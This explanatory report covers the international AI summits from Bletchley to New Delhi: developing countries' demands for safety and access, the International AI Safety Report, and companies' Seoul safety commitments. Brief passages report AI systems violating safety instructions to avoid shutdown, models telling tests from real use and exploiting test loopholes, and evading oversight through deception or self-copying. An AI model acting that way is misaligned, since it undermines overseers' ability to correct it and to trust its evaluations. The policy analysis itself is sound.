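# The International AI Summits and Developing Countries' Demand for Safe and Accessible AI

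## How the summits work and what developing countries ask for

At the international AI summits, governments and AI companies try to agree on how to handle advanced AI, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day (many documents call this frontier AI). Researchers and civil-society groups also attend. Four summits have taken place since November 2023. They usually produce voluntary company pledges and joint political declarations, which governments sign or endorse but which are not legally binding.

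Developing countries (low- and middle-income countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America) come to these meetings asking for rules that keep AI from harming their people and for access, meaning the practical ability to use, adapt or build AI themselves. Many also ask to help write the rules, which others now write.

| Date | Place | Host | Official name |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit |
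| May 2024 | Seoul | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | AI Seoul Summit |
| February 2025 | Paris | France | AI Action Summit |
| February 2026 | New Delhi | India | AI Impact Summit |

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital networks, described the summits in its *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* as the central venue for international work on AI governance. During the New Delhi meeting, Swiss President Guy Parmelin announced that Geneva would host a fifth summit in June 2027, as Digital Watch reported in *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*.

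### A series without a treaty

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) points out that the AI summits began without a treaty. They still have no treaty, permanent secretariat or fixed membership. Many other international conferences grow out of a treaty. In climate policy, for example, governments first agreed a convention, which created the secretariat that now organises the annual conferences.

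The host government organizes nearly every part of a summit. Governments choose each host case by case, and the host then decides whom to invite. For the Bletchley Park summit, the British government invited 27 countries and the European Union. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African states on the list. The guest list for Seoul was the same, while France expected more than 90 countries in Paris. The host also chooses the subjects, which Velasco and colleagues found have largely followed its own national priorities. The host's officials draft the declaration, negotiate the wording with other delegations and publish the text with the names of the governments that accept it.

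This looseness has had advantages. A prime minister or president who can shape a summit has a reason to put effort into it, and that effort has attracted other leaders and the heads of the big AI companies. Before the Paris meeting, GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* described the series as the only AI forum that had involved both the United States and China from its beginning. But the looseness also weakens continuity, because topics change from one host to the next and no official body is responsible for checking whether governments and companies kept their promises. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) credits each meeting with some progress but describes the results so far as limited and non-binding, and a global treaty as a distant prospect.

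Hosts are now known through 2028, but Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in an update of *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, still found informal structures, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat. The nearest thing to a standing institution is a recurring scientific review of the evidence, which the countries at Bletchley Park commissioned. For its latest edition, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) each nominated an adviser.

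The format creates two problems for developing countries. They can attend only if invited, because the summits have no membership. And if one host promises them computing power or training, no one is obliged to put that promise on the next summit's agenda.

### What "safety" means at these meetings

The word covers several different problems, and much confusion at the summits comes from speakers using it to mean different ones.

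Misuse means that a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, for instance in a fraud or a cyberattack. Loss of control means that a system acts against its instructions and people cannot reliably stop it. In laboratory tests, AI systems have already violated safety instructions to avoid a shutdown, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by 40 scientists and other experts from all regions. A malfunction can cause harm without anyone intending it. For example, a chatbot can fluently state a falsehood to someone who asks about a symptom, and reportedly one in four chatbot conversations concerns health or wellness. Everyday harms include bias, where a poorly designed or tested system treats some groups unfairly, and deepfake pornography, which mostly targets women.

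"Security" implies an adversary. In the narrow sense it means protecting AI systems from people who want to steal or sabotage them, though governments also use the word for national security. The pledges companies made at Seoul cover both safety and security. The companies promised to red-team their models, a safety measure in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and to secure their model weights, the parameters a model learns in training.

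"Trustworthy AI" is usually the broadest of these terms, covering fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability as well as technical reliability. Diplomats often combine the terms. For example, one theme of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 was "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The choice of term still matters, because a government can endorse trustworthy AI without agreeing to anything about how companies test their most capable models.

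African governments define what AI safety covers differently. The African Union's 2024 strategy, which Okolo and Raji (2026) analyse in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, sorts risks into environmental risks, system-level risks, structural risks and risks to African values. It includes electronic waste and data centres' water use. It also counts unequal access to AI as a structural risk, so on its view lack of access is a harm that safety policy should address.

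### The layers of access

Access has several layers, and a country can be well supplied with one and have almost nothing of another.

The bottom layer is connectivity. In 2026 some 76% of the world's people use the internet, but the share is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones, according to ITU estimates that IT-Online summarised in *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026). A missing signal explains only part of this, since 97% of people live within reach of at least a 3G network. Phones and prices explain more. Only 57% of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone. A mobile data package costs 1.2% of income per head in the median country but 6.1% in the least developed countries, Bika reports in *2bn still offline as AI era takes off*, against a common affordability target of 2%. The faster networks that suit heavy AI use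 are scarcer still: 5G reaches 86% of people in high-income countries and 4% in low-income ones. (A year earlier ITU had put internet use in low-income countries at 23%. It revises its estimates, so the difference from 32% should not be read as one year's growth.)

Compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models, is concentrated in two countries. The United Nations panel reports that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. Europe, Japan, the Gulf states and every developing country other than China shared the remaining 10%. Data centres as a whole are less concentrated, with almost half in the United States according to a count cited by Okolo and Raji. This difference suggests that a country can have many ordinary data centres and still lack the computing power needed for AI.

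These figures show only where computing power is located. A company in Nairobi can rent computing power in Virginia, which is enough for many uses. But the supplier can cut off the service, and the panel treats this as a source of coercive power. Most governments cannot avoid this dependence by building their own clusters from domestic parts, because a single company has 80% or more of the world market at several steps of the supply chain, including the design of AI chips and the production of the most advanced ones.

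Models are just as concentrated. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, those in China produced 35, and those in the rest of the world produced 13. Private companies produced 91% of notable models. A country without its own models can either pay to use one on a company's servers or download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run.

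Safety and access conflict most plainly over open-weight models. With an open-weight model, sensitive data can stay in the country, local engineers can adapt the system to their own needs, and the developer cannot revoke access. These are large advantages for a ministry of health in a poor country. But anyone can also remove the safeguards, and the developer can neither see the misuse nor intervene. The panel rates a developer's ability to limit misuse of open models as almost none. Developers have the most control over closed models, but the panel judges the protection insufficient even there.

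Access also depends on language, because a model that works badly in Hausa or Quechua is of little use to people who speak nothing else. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but AI developers build and test for a small fraction of them. A shortage of data only partly explains this gap, since the panel cites an estimate that over 1,000 languages already have the social, digital and data foundations for meaningful inclusion in AI systems. Current models also produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, and safeguards designed elsewhere may miss local forms of abuse. The panel gives the example of a scam in East Africa that runs over mobile money platforms in local languages.

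Skills are harder to measure, and the available figures are indirect. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 70% of children in low- and middle-income countries cannot read and understand a simple text by the age of ten. They also cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI talent moves abroad, mostly to places with higher salaries and better equipment. A government can buy chips faster than it can improve literacy or keep skilled people from leaving. It also needs its own experts to judge what it has bought, and most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

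Full access to AI includes a voice in making its rules. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, counts 118 countries that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance, and it reports that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. The panel warns that a country that relies on foreign models and cloud services may gain the use of AI but lose practical control over standards and safeguards. The demand for a voice also has a longer history. Gillwald (2026), in *From Davos to New Delhi, Rupture of Global Order Tests AI Governance*, argues that the existing rules of trade and finance have mostly served the powerful, and that developing countries were saying so at the UN long before Western leaders conceded the point. The article is a polemical opinion piece, but it helps explain why developing countries may be suspicious when they are invited to endorse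 rules that others have drafted.

### Who uses AI

The figures on use reflect all these layers combined. Microsoft publishes the most regular series, which estimates from usage data the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product. In the second quarter of 2026, the share was 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, Blu Radio reports in *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica*.

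The gap in AI use between the North and the South was 10.6 percentage points in the second half of 2025, based on figures in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and had grown to 12.6 points by mid-2026. Over that period, use grew at similar rates, about 17% in the North and 15% in the South, so the gap widened partly because the North started from a much higher level. The measure does not yet include some new AI services, and Microsoft expects a broader count to raise China's figure in particular, according to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*.

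AI use also varies widely among the countries averaged together as "the South". It stood at 25.9% in Colombia and 20.2% in Brazil, not so far from the 31.3% that Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports for the United States in the first quarter. In many low-income countries, the UN Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* estimates that use is close to 5%. The same agency finds that nearly 70% of the world's AI users live in developing countries, which is consistent with low rates of use because most of the world's people live there.

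Whether people benefit from AI can depend on other services, such as clinics and follow-up care. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can end in blindness. The United Nations panel notes that the screening saved patients' sight because a care network already existed to treat those who needed it.

This is why developing countries ask for more than cheap subscriptions, and why so much of the argument at the UN concerns capacity-building, the UN's term for training, funding and technical help that let a country develop, use and oversee AI itself. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the July 2026 Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The ranking covers both rich and poor governments, and it does not prove that any of them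 care little about safety, since the capacity they want includes the ability to oversee AI. But money and diplomatic attention are limited, and governments can now divide them between summits where the host chooses the guests and a UN dialogue open to all 193 member states. It is not yet clear whether a government that asks for both safety and access will get both, or through which forum.

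## Bletchley Park, November 2023: the first joint statement on the risks of advanced AI

The first AI summit was mainly about the dangers of the most capable models, and access for developing countries came up only in passing. Ministers, company heads and researchers met at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The governments signed a political statement, the Bletchley Declaration, and commissioned a scientific report that has since appeared in three editions. Some developing countries signed the Declaration, and they also nominate advisers to the report.

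### Why Britain called the meeting

The idea of a global AI summit predates the alarm about advanced AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that in 2018 a House of Lords committee suggested holding one in London on the ethical use of AI. The committee wanted it to take place by the end of 2019, but this did not happen. Its main concerns were bias, privacy and the market power of big technology companies, and it thought talk of superintelligent machines was far from reality.

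The subject changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 leading AI researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The three company heads met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that month and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. Sunak announced one in June, so the companies whose products the summit would discuss had helped to bring it about.

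Sunak hosted the summit partly because the British economy was weak and he was counting on technology for growth, but he also wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". In a speech shortly before the summit, he complained that only the developers tested the most advanced models and said governments should not rely on them to check their own work. He also said Britain would not rush to regulate. Peter Kyle, the opposition's technology spokesman, asked why a government that warned of such grave risks would not bind the companies by law.

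### The guest list and the dispute over China

The host's choice of subject partly explains why the guest list was so short. Few countries have companies that build frontier models, and Sunak argued that any serious safety strategy had to begin with the leading AI powers. The UK government (2023) described the participants as leading AI nations, a label that fits the United States and China better than Kenya or Rwanda. Those smaller countries were probably invited to make the meeting more regionally diverse.

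Hawks in Sunak's own Conservative Party opposed inviting China, while his team thought an agreement without China would mean far less. Nobody was sure that Beijing would accept, but it sent a delegation, which endorsed the Declaration. Ritchie and colleagues call the Declaration the first joint commitment on global AI risk by all the leading AI nations. In his closing address (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023), Sunak treated the signatures as proof that the invitation had been right.

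China, however, was not in the smaller group that met on the second day to discuss how governments and companies could test new models together. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the leaders of ten countries and the European Union, along with executives from OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers. All ten countries were rich: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and Britain. No developing country was in the group, although ten of them had signed a statement the day before about why testing was needed.

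### What the governments signed

The full text is in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration is not legally binding, so the strength of its commitments depends largely on the verbs it uses.

The signatories begin by affirming that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible. They want it to benefit everyone in fields such as health, education, food security and clean energy, and they link these uses to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

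The signatories then turn to AI already used in housing, employment, education, health care and the courts. They list human rights, fairness, transparency, bias, privacy and human oversight among the matters that need attention, mention deceptive content as a further risk, and call all of these "critically important".

The statement's best-known passage is about frontier AI, which the governments define by comparison with the best models of the day, so the definition moves as the technology improves. They also include some narrow systems with dangerous abilities. They trace the danger to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a broad phrase that covers loss of control. They say these problems arise partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do. They are most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about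 AI that amplifies disinformation. They then accept, in the strongest words of the text, that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intends it.

The governments "resolve" to work more closely on frontier risks and to bring in further countries, but signing does not oblige them to pass any law. Countries should consider a proportionate approach that favours innovation, may classify risks according to their own circumstances, and will act "as appropriate".

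The signatories hold everyone responsible for safety to some extent, but assign a "particularly strong responsibility" to those who develop frontier AI, especially systems that are unusually powerful and potentially harmful. These developers should test and evaluate their systems. The governments also "encourage" them to be as transparent as suits the context about how they plan to measure, monitor and reduce harmful capabilities. The text contains no deadline, no threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, and no body to check on the developers. The companies themselves made more specific promises at Seoul in May 2024.

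The closing paragraphs set out a two-part agenda. The governments would build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks, and each would develop its own policies, with better tests and more expertise in government. They also agreed to support an international network of safety research, continue an inclusive global dialogue and meet again in 2024.

### Developing countries at Bletchley

Ten of the 28 countries that signed were low- or middle-income at the time: Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Türkiye and Ukraine. (The European Union also signed, which is why some accounts give 29 signatories. New Zealand joined in October 2024.)

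Only one sentence in the Declaration mentions developing countries by name. The signatories note the importance of inclusive AI and of bridging the digital divide, and they "welcome" policies that "could help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building" and use AI for sustainable growth. This is weaker than their language on frontier risk, where they resolve to cooperate. They don't say who would pay for training or supply it, and they don't mention computing power, open-weight models or local languages.

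Still, the demand for access was present from the start. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, told the opening session that countries have equal rights to develop and use AI whatever their size. Many poorer governments could agree with that, but China was also partly complaining about American export controls, which had restricted its purchases of the most advanced computing chips since October 2022. Kenya and Nigeria, by contrast, did not have the money or the electricity to run such chips in large numbers, even if they were freely on sale.

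The sentence on capacity-building did give developing countries something to cite later, since it mentioned the development gap in a text on AI safety that both the United States and China had signed.

### Distant dangers and present harms

Before the summit opened, more than a hundred trade unions, rights groups and other organisations objected to its priorities in an open letter to Sunak. They argued that it focused on remote, speculative dangers and favoured big technology companies, while shutting out the workers and communities AI was already affecting. A meeting about future catastrophes had little to offer people who were losing jobs to algorithms or being misidentified by facial recognition.

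The disagreement continued inside the summit. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* describes a polite but fundamental split over what the problem was. At one end were people who feared AI could threaten humanity's existence, as the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell had forcefully argued in the weeks before. The account still counts the summit as progress because it created a working international policy community that would meet again.

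The organisers answered that they had deliberately chosen a narrow subject. In a note on the summit's scope, the government said it thought existing international forums and national governments were better placed to handle misinformation, bias and job losses, and that it did not mean to play these problems down. Ministers also told the UK Parliament they had gathered views from hundreds of stakeholders before the meeting. This only partly answers the charge of exclusion, since the stakeholders they mentioned were British.

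The critics were right about what the follow-up would focus on. The signatories called present harms critically important, but their agenda covers only frontier risk. The organisers had a point that a two-day meeting on every harm of AI might have agreed on very little. However, their defence also assumed that national governments could deal with the everyday harms, which is much more plausible for the UK than for a country with few AI specialists and no regulator that can examine a foreign company's product.

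### The International AI Safety Report

The summit's main scientific product was meant to settle some of these arguments with evidence. Sunak took the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. Every country represented at Bletchley agreed to nominate experts, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, agreed to chair the work. (Bengio now also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI.)

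Governments have less control over this report than over the IPCC's summaries for policymakers, which they approve line by line. Bengio's team of independent researchers writes the text and has the final say. Governments nominate advisers, who comment on the report's scope and drafts. For the 2025 edition, Kenya's and Nigeria's advisers came from ministries, and India's and Brazil's from universities. Nominating an adviser therefore shows that a government supports the process but does not commit it to the findings. Britain's safety institute supplies much of the secretariat, although the British government agreed to leave the scientists independent.

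| Edition | Contributors | Who nominated advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | 75 experts | 30 countries, the EU and the UN |
| First full edition, January 2025 | 96 experts | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |
| Second full edition, February 2026 | More than 100 experts | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |

The 30 countries were the 28 from Bletchley plus Mexico and New Zealand. Only the United States, which had previously nominated an official from its Commerce Department, dropped out in 2026. The American government commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final version. Researchers at American universities continued to write and review it. China and all the developing countries stayed.

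#### What it concludes about risk

The interim edition of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) treats scams, fake media, biased decisions and privacy violations as harms that AI was already causing or could clearly cause. The experts could not agree on how likely mass unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism and loss of human control were, or when they might happen. They agreed that no existing technique could give a numerical guarantee that an advanced model was safe.

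One adviser, Ciarán Seoighe, whom Ireland had nominated, objected in the report's appendix that its tone was excessively negative and might leave policymakers with the impression that nothing they did would help. Seoighe also wanted more on education, democracy and human rights, continuing the dispute from Bletchley.

By January 2025 the evidence had changed. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (harms that arise when society as a whole comes to rely on AI). In some experiments a model had written better plans for producing biological weapons than experts with internet access had, and one company had raised its rating of that risk from low to medium. Making such a weapon still took substantial additional resources and skill. Experts broadly agreed that the models of the time could not escape human control, but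 they disagreed about the coming years, with some considering a loss of control implausible and others considering it likely.

The 2025 edition also named a problem governments face, the "evidence dilemma". Measures taken early, on thin evidence, may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for proof may leave it too late to act. New evidence emerged even before the report was published in January. After its writers stopped work on 5 December 2024, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were so much better than those of earlier models that Bengio had to add a note at the front.

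The 2026 edition reports more evidence from real incidents. Criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a biological weapon. The edition judged that AI systems still lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, but its evidence runs only to December 2025.

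#### What it says about unequal access

The interim edition has a short chapter on the "global AI divide". It covers shortages of computing power and skills, unreliable electricity, and the concern that systems used around the world mainly reflect the values of large Western companies. It also describes the many workers in poorer countries who already contribute to AI by labelling data and screening disturbing content for low pay. Researchers call this "ghost work" because customers rarely know of it. Bengio said the next edition should cover the divide in more detail.

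The 2025 International AI Safety Report traces the divide in AI research and development between rich and poor countries mainly to the price of computing power. At the time, a top AI chip cost $20,000 to $30,000, and developers typically used thousands or tens of thousands of them to train a leading model. Ten thousand chips would cost $200 million to $300 million, not including buildings or electricity. Training costs were growing two- to threefold a year and could pass $1 billion for a single model by 2027. Researchers in poorer countries mostly had to work with open-weight models from abroad.

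The 2025 edition finds that attempts to close the divide had not succeeded, which is awkward for anyone who favours capacity-building. There was no evidence that training programmes in poorer countries had led to significant AI models, and nobody knew whether new data centres there would attract skilled people or stand idle for lack of them. The report mentions a $1 billion Microsoft project in Kenya that includes a data centre, and concludes that such investments will widen access to computing power but do little to close the research gap.

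This is a demanding test, though. Few developing countries expect to build a model that rivals OpenAI's. A training programme that produced no famous model might still give a health ministry people who can adapt an existing one or notice when it fails. The 2025 edition contained little evidence on whether training programmes do this.

The 2026 edition drops the chapter. After consultations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the report to "emerging risks" at the frontier, where the science is least certain, and left bias, privacy, copyright and the environment to other bodies, including the UN panel. This division of labour is sensible and allows more rigorous work on the dangers that first brought governments to Bletchley, but it leaves the summits' own scientific report without a chapter on the question that matters most to many of the developing countries advising it.

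Part of the subject still appears elsewhere in the text, in a passage on distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Developers can use it to pass on advanced abilities cheaply, in some cases with as few as 1,000 examples. Together with methods that spread computing across many sites, this makes it easier for people without huge data centres to build powerful systems. Distillation spreads both useful and dangerous abilities, including those of models whose makers never released the weights, but it cannot push the frontier forward because it needs a stronger model to copy.

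India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, brought access back into the report with a foreword to the 2026 edition, published just before India hosted the fourth summit. He wrote that for India and the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, and fair access to computing power and data is essential. The foreword goes well beyond the Bletchley Declaration's single sentence on access.

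#### Who can check the models

Institutional readiness is an obstacle because testing has become harder even for the best-equipped laboratories. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice. Some test questions have leaked into the training data. More models can distinguish tests from real use, and some exploit loopholes in the tests. Developers also keep much of what they know about their models private.

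A government without its own testers has to trust other people's test results. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a comparison of 24 countries as of August 2026, finds that high-income countries are well ahead in their overall readiness to govern advanced AI, with stronger safety research, evaluation and specialised public bodies. Upper-middle-income countries and poorer ones score substantially lower, at about the same level. Countries with similar incomes have different strengths, so income does not explain all the differences. The comparison includes only three lower-middle- or low-income countries, too few to show how most poorer governments would cope.

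## Seoul, May 2024: company commitments and safety institutes

At Bletchley Park, governments said that the makers of frontier models should test them, but did not say what a company should do if a test went badly. In Seoul six months later, 16 companies promised to decide in advance which risks would make them stop, and to publish those decisions before the next summit. Ten governments also agreed to connect their safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks.

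South Korea and Britain co-hosted the meeting on 21 and 22 May 2024. Heads of government met by video on the first day, and ministers met on the second.

### Four texts and their signatories

| Text | Who joined | China |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | Did not sign |
| Statement of Intent on AI safety science, annexed to the Declaration | The same leaders | Did not sign |
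| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May | 16 companies, later 20 | One Chinese company, later three |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Did not sign |

The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains all three government texts. The leaders came from the same ten rich countries that had discussed model testing in the small group at Bletchley. Their main addition was to call safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", which formally put access beside safety for the first time at these meetings.

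Developing countries joined only the ministerial statement. Nine of its 27 signatories were low- or middle-income countries: India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Türkiye and Ukraine. China sent officials, academics and company representatives to Seoul, but the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list it as a signatory, and the law firm Freshfields also notes its absence. Brazil, which had signed at Bletchley, is not listed either. The announcement gives no reason for either absence. Seoul therefore produced no government text signed by both the United States and China. At Bletchley, Sunak had cited such a text as proof that he was right to invite Beijing.

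The ministers described the dangers more precisely than the Bletchley signatories had. They named two abilities that could make a model a severe risk: giving real help to people outside government who want chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work out with companies and researchers at what point such risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. They did not commit to producing these proposals or say what would happen to them afterwards.

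The ministers also went further on inclusion than governments had at Bletchley, where they had only welcomed policies that could help developing countries build capacity. In Seoul they gave the subject its own section and said they were "committed to promoting AI education", including through capacity-building. They recognised a need for joint research and training with developing countries, so that these countries could design and develop AI as well as use it, and encouraged them to take part in discussions on governance. In the section on safety, they added that test methods should take account of different cultures and languages, which made language a matter of safety as well as access. The leaders said more vaguely that they wanted to bridge divides between countries and "actively include" many voices, and did not mention developing countries by name.

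Neither group offered money or computing power, or set a date. The ministers did commit to easier access to "AI-related resources", but for small companies, universities and individuals rather than for poorer countries.

### What the companies promised

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary. The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, has eight numbered paragraphs. They amount to five steps:

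1. The company assesses the risks of a frontier model before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It should also consider results from outside testers where appropriate.
2. It sets thresholds, the points at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. It explains how it chose them and gives examples. It should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed one.
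3. It says how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for instance by changing how the model behaves or by protecting unreleased weights from thieves.
4. It states what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk is low enough. If no safeguard can achieve that, it will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".
5. It publishes all this as a safety framework before the Paris summit, gives people responsibility and resources for it, and reports publicly on how it carries the framework out. It may withhold sensitive information.

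One threshold in Meta's framework, for example, covers a catastrophic outcome in which a model breaks into a fully patched company network from start to finish without human help. Meta describes the scenario and the abilities a model would need, so that its staff know what to test for. But the threshold applies only if the model would "uniquely" make the attack possible, so Meta's model would not meet it if a rival's could already do the same.

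Each company writes its own thresholds, chooses the tests and judges the results. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance schemes, finds that no other arrangement in its sample combines such weak institutions with such a large gap in technical ability between the overseers and those they oversee. In May 2024 there was already reason to doubt the companies' commitments. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before release, but three of them had not yet given Britain's institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

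For developing countries, the most important detail is the phrase "home governments", which the text defines as the governments of the countries where the companies have their headquarters. Companies may consult their home governments when they set thresholds, and should share with them, where appropriate, information too sensitive to publish. The text gives other governments no such role, regardless of how many of their citizens use the companies' products.

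### Which companies signed and what they published

Nine of the first 16 signatories were American, and only Zhipu AI, from China, was based in a developing country. None came from Africa, Latin America or India. This partly reflects where companies build frontier models, but it also means that nearly all the signatories' home governments are those of rich countries. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) presented the group as global, with some justification, since it included rivals from the United States, China and the Gulf.

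Britain added more companies to the official list on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The list now has 20 companies. The table shows when each company published a framework and the score the framework received in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

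| Company | Home country | Safety framework | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Before Seoul | 34% |
| OpenAI | United States | Before Seoul | 33% |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | By early 2025 | 24% |
| Meta | United States | By early 2025 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | United States (Google) | Before Seoul | 20% |
| Amazon | United States | By early 2025 | 18% |
| Microsoft | United States | By early 2025 | 18% |
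| xAI | United States | Draft in February 2025, final in August | 16% |
| NVIDIA (added later) | United States | Later in 2025 | 16% |
| Magic (added later) | United States | By early 2025 | 11% |
| Naver | South Korea | By early 2025 | 10% |
| Cohere | Canada | By early 2025 | 8% |
| IBM | United States | Summary of existing practices only | – |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | For on-device AI only | – |
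| Inflection AI | United States | None | – |
| Mistral AI | France | None | – |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | None | – |
| Zhipu AI | China | None | – |
| 01.AI (added later) | China | None | – |
| MiniMax (added later) | China | None | – |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies when they signed, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. Soon after the Paris deadline, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed frameworks from 11 of the 20 companies, counting xAI's draft. A later version adds NVIDIA, bringing the total to 12. The most recent full count, in the 2026 revision of a review by Stelling and colleagues, was also 12.

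*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts the remaining eight companies as having broken their promise. IBM and Samsung published something narrower than they had agreed to, and the other six, including all three Chinese signatories, published no framework. Chinese developers have a separate set of pledges at home that resembles the Seoul text, but it does not replace the frameworks those three companies promised to publish. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign in Seoul.

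Several of the companies with no framework, including Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute, release open-weight models, which poorer countries can adapt most easily. Meta has both released open-weight models and published a framework. Still, a developing country that chooses an open-weight model for the control it offers may find that the maker has never said which severe risks it tested for.

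#### How good the frameworks are

Publishing a document did not always fulfil the pledge. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the first 16 signatories nine days after the deadline and found that ten had not delivered everything they promised. Meta and xAI were among the ten, although both had published something. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

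Stelling and colleagues, who work at the research group SaferAI, looked at the 12 published frameworks in more detail. They used 65 criteria, taken largely from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and who inside it makes the decisions. The median score was 18%, measured against a standard that is deliberately high for an industry with only a few years' practice. A company that copied the best provision on each point from its competitors would score 54%, so much of the shortfall concerns measures that at least one AI company has already put in writing.

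Some of the gaps concern the dangers that led governments to start the summits. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many wrote of "severe" or "acceptable" risk without saying how to measure it. No company promised to let outside testers write their reports without interference.

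The scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they do, so they can underrate a careful firm with a thin document and overrate one with an impressive document that nobody follows. xAI, for example, promised to share evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on its testing. The reviewers also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

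### Why companies changed their promises

The signatories expected their methods to change as the science developed and agreed to explain changes publicly, but they have not done so consistently. In its draft, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but in the final version it said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind removed several measurable thresholds and began allowing itself to justify a release by arguing that the model added little risk compared with competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these revisions.

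In February 2026 Anthropic made a bigger change, which it explained at length. It dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The change followed the Seoul procedure for revisions, but it weakened the kind of promise that had made the Seoul text remarkable, a promise to stop when safeguards are not good enough. Anthropic has since revised the policy four more times, up to version 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

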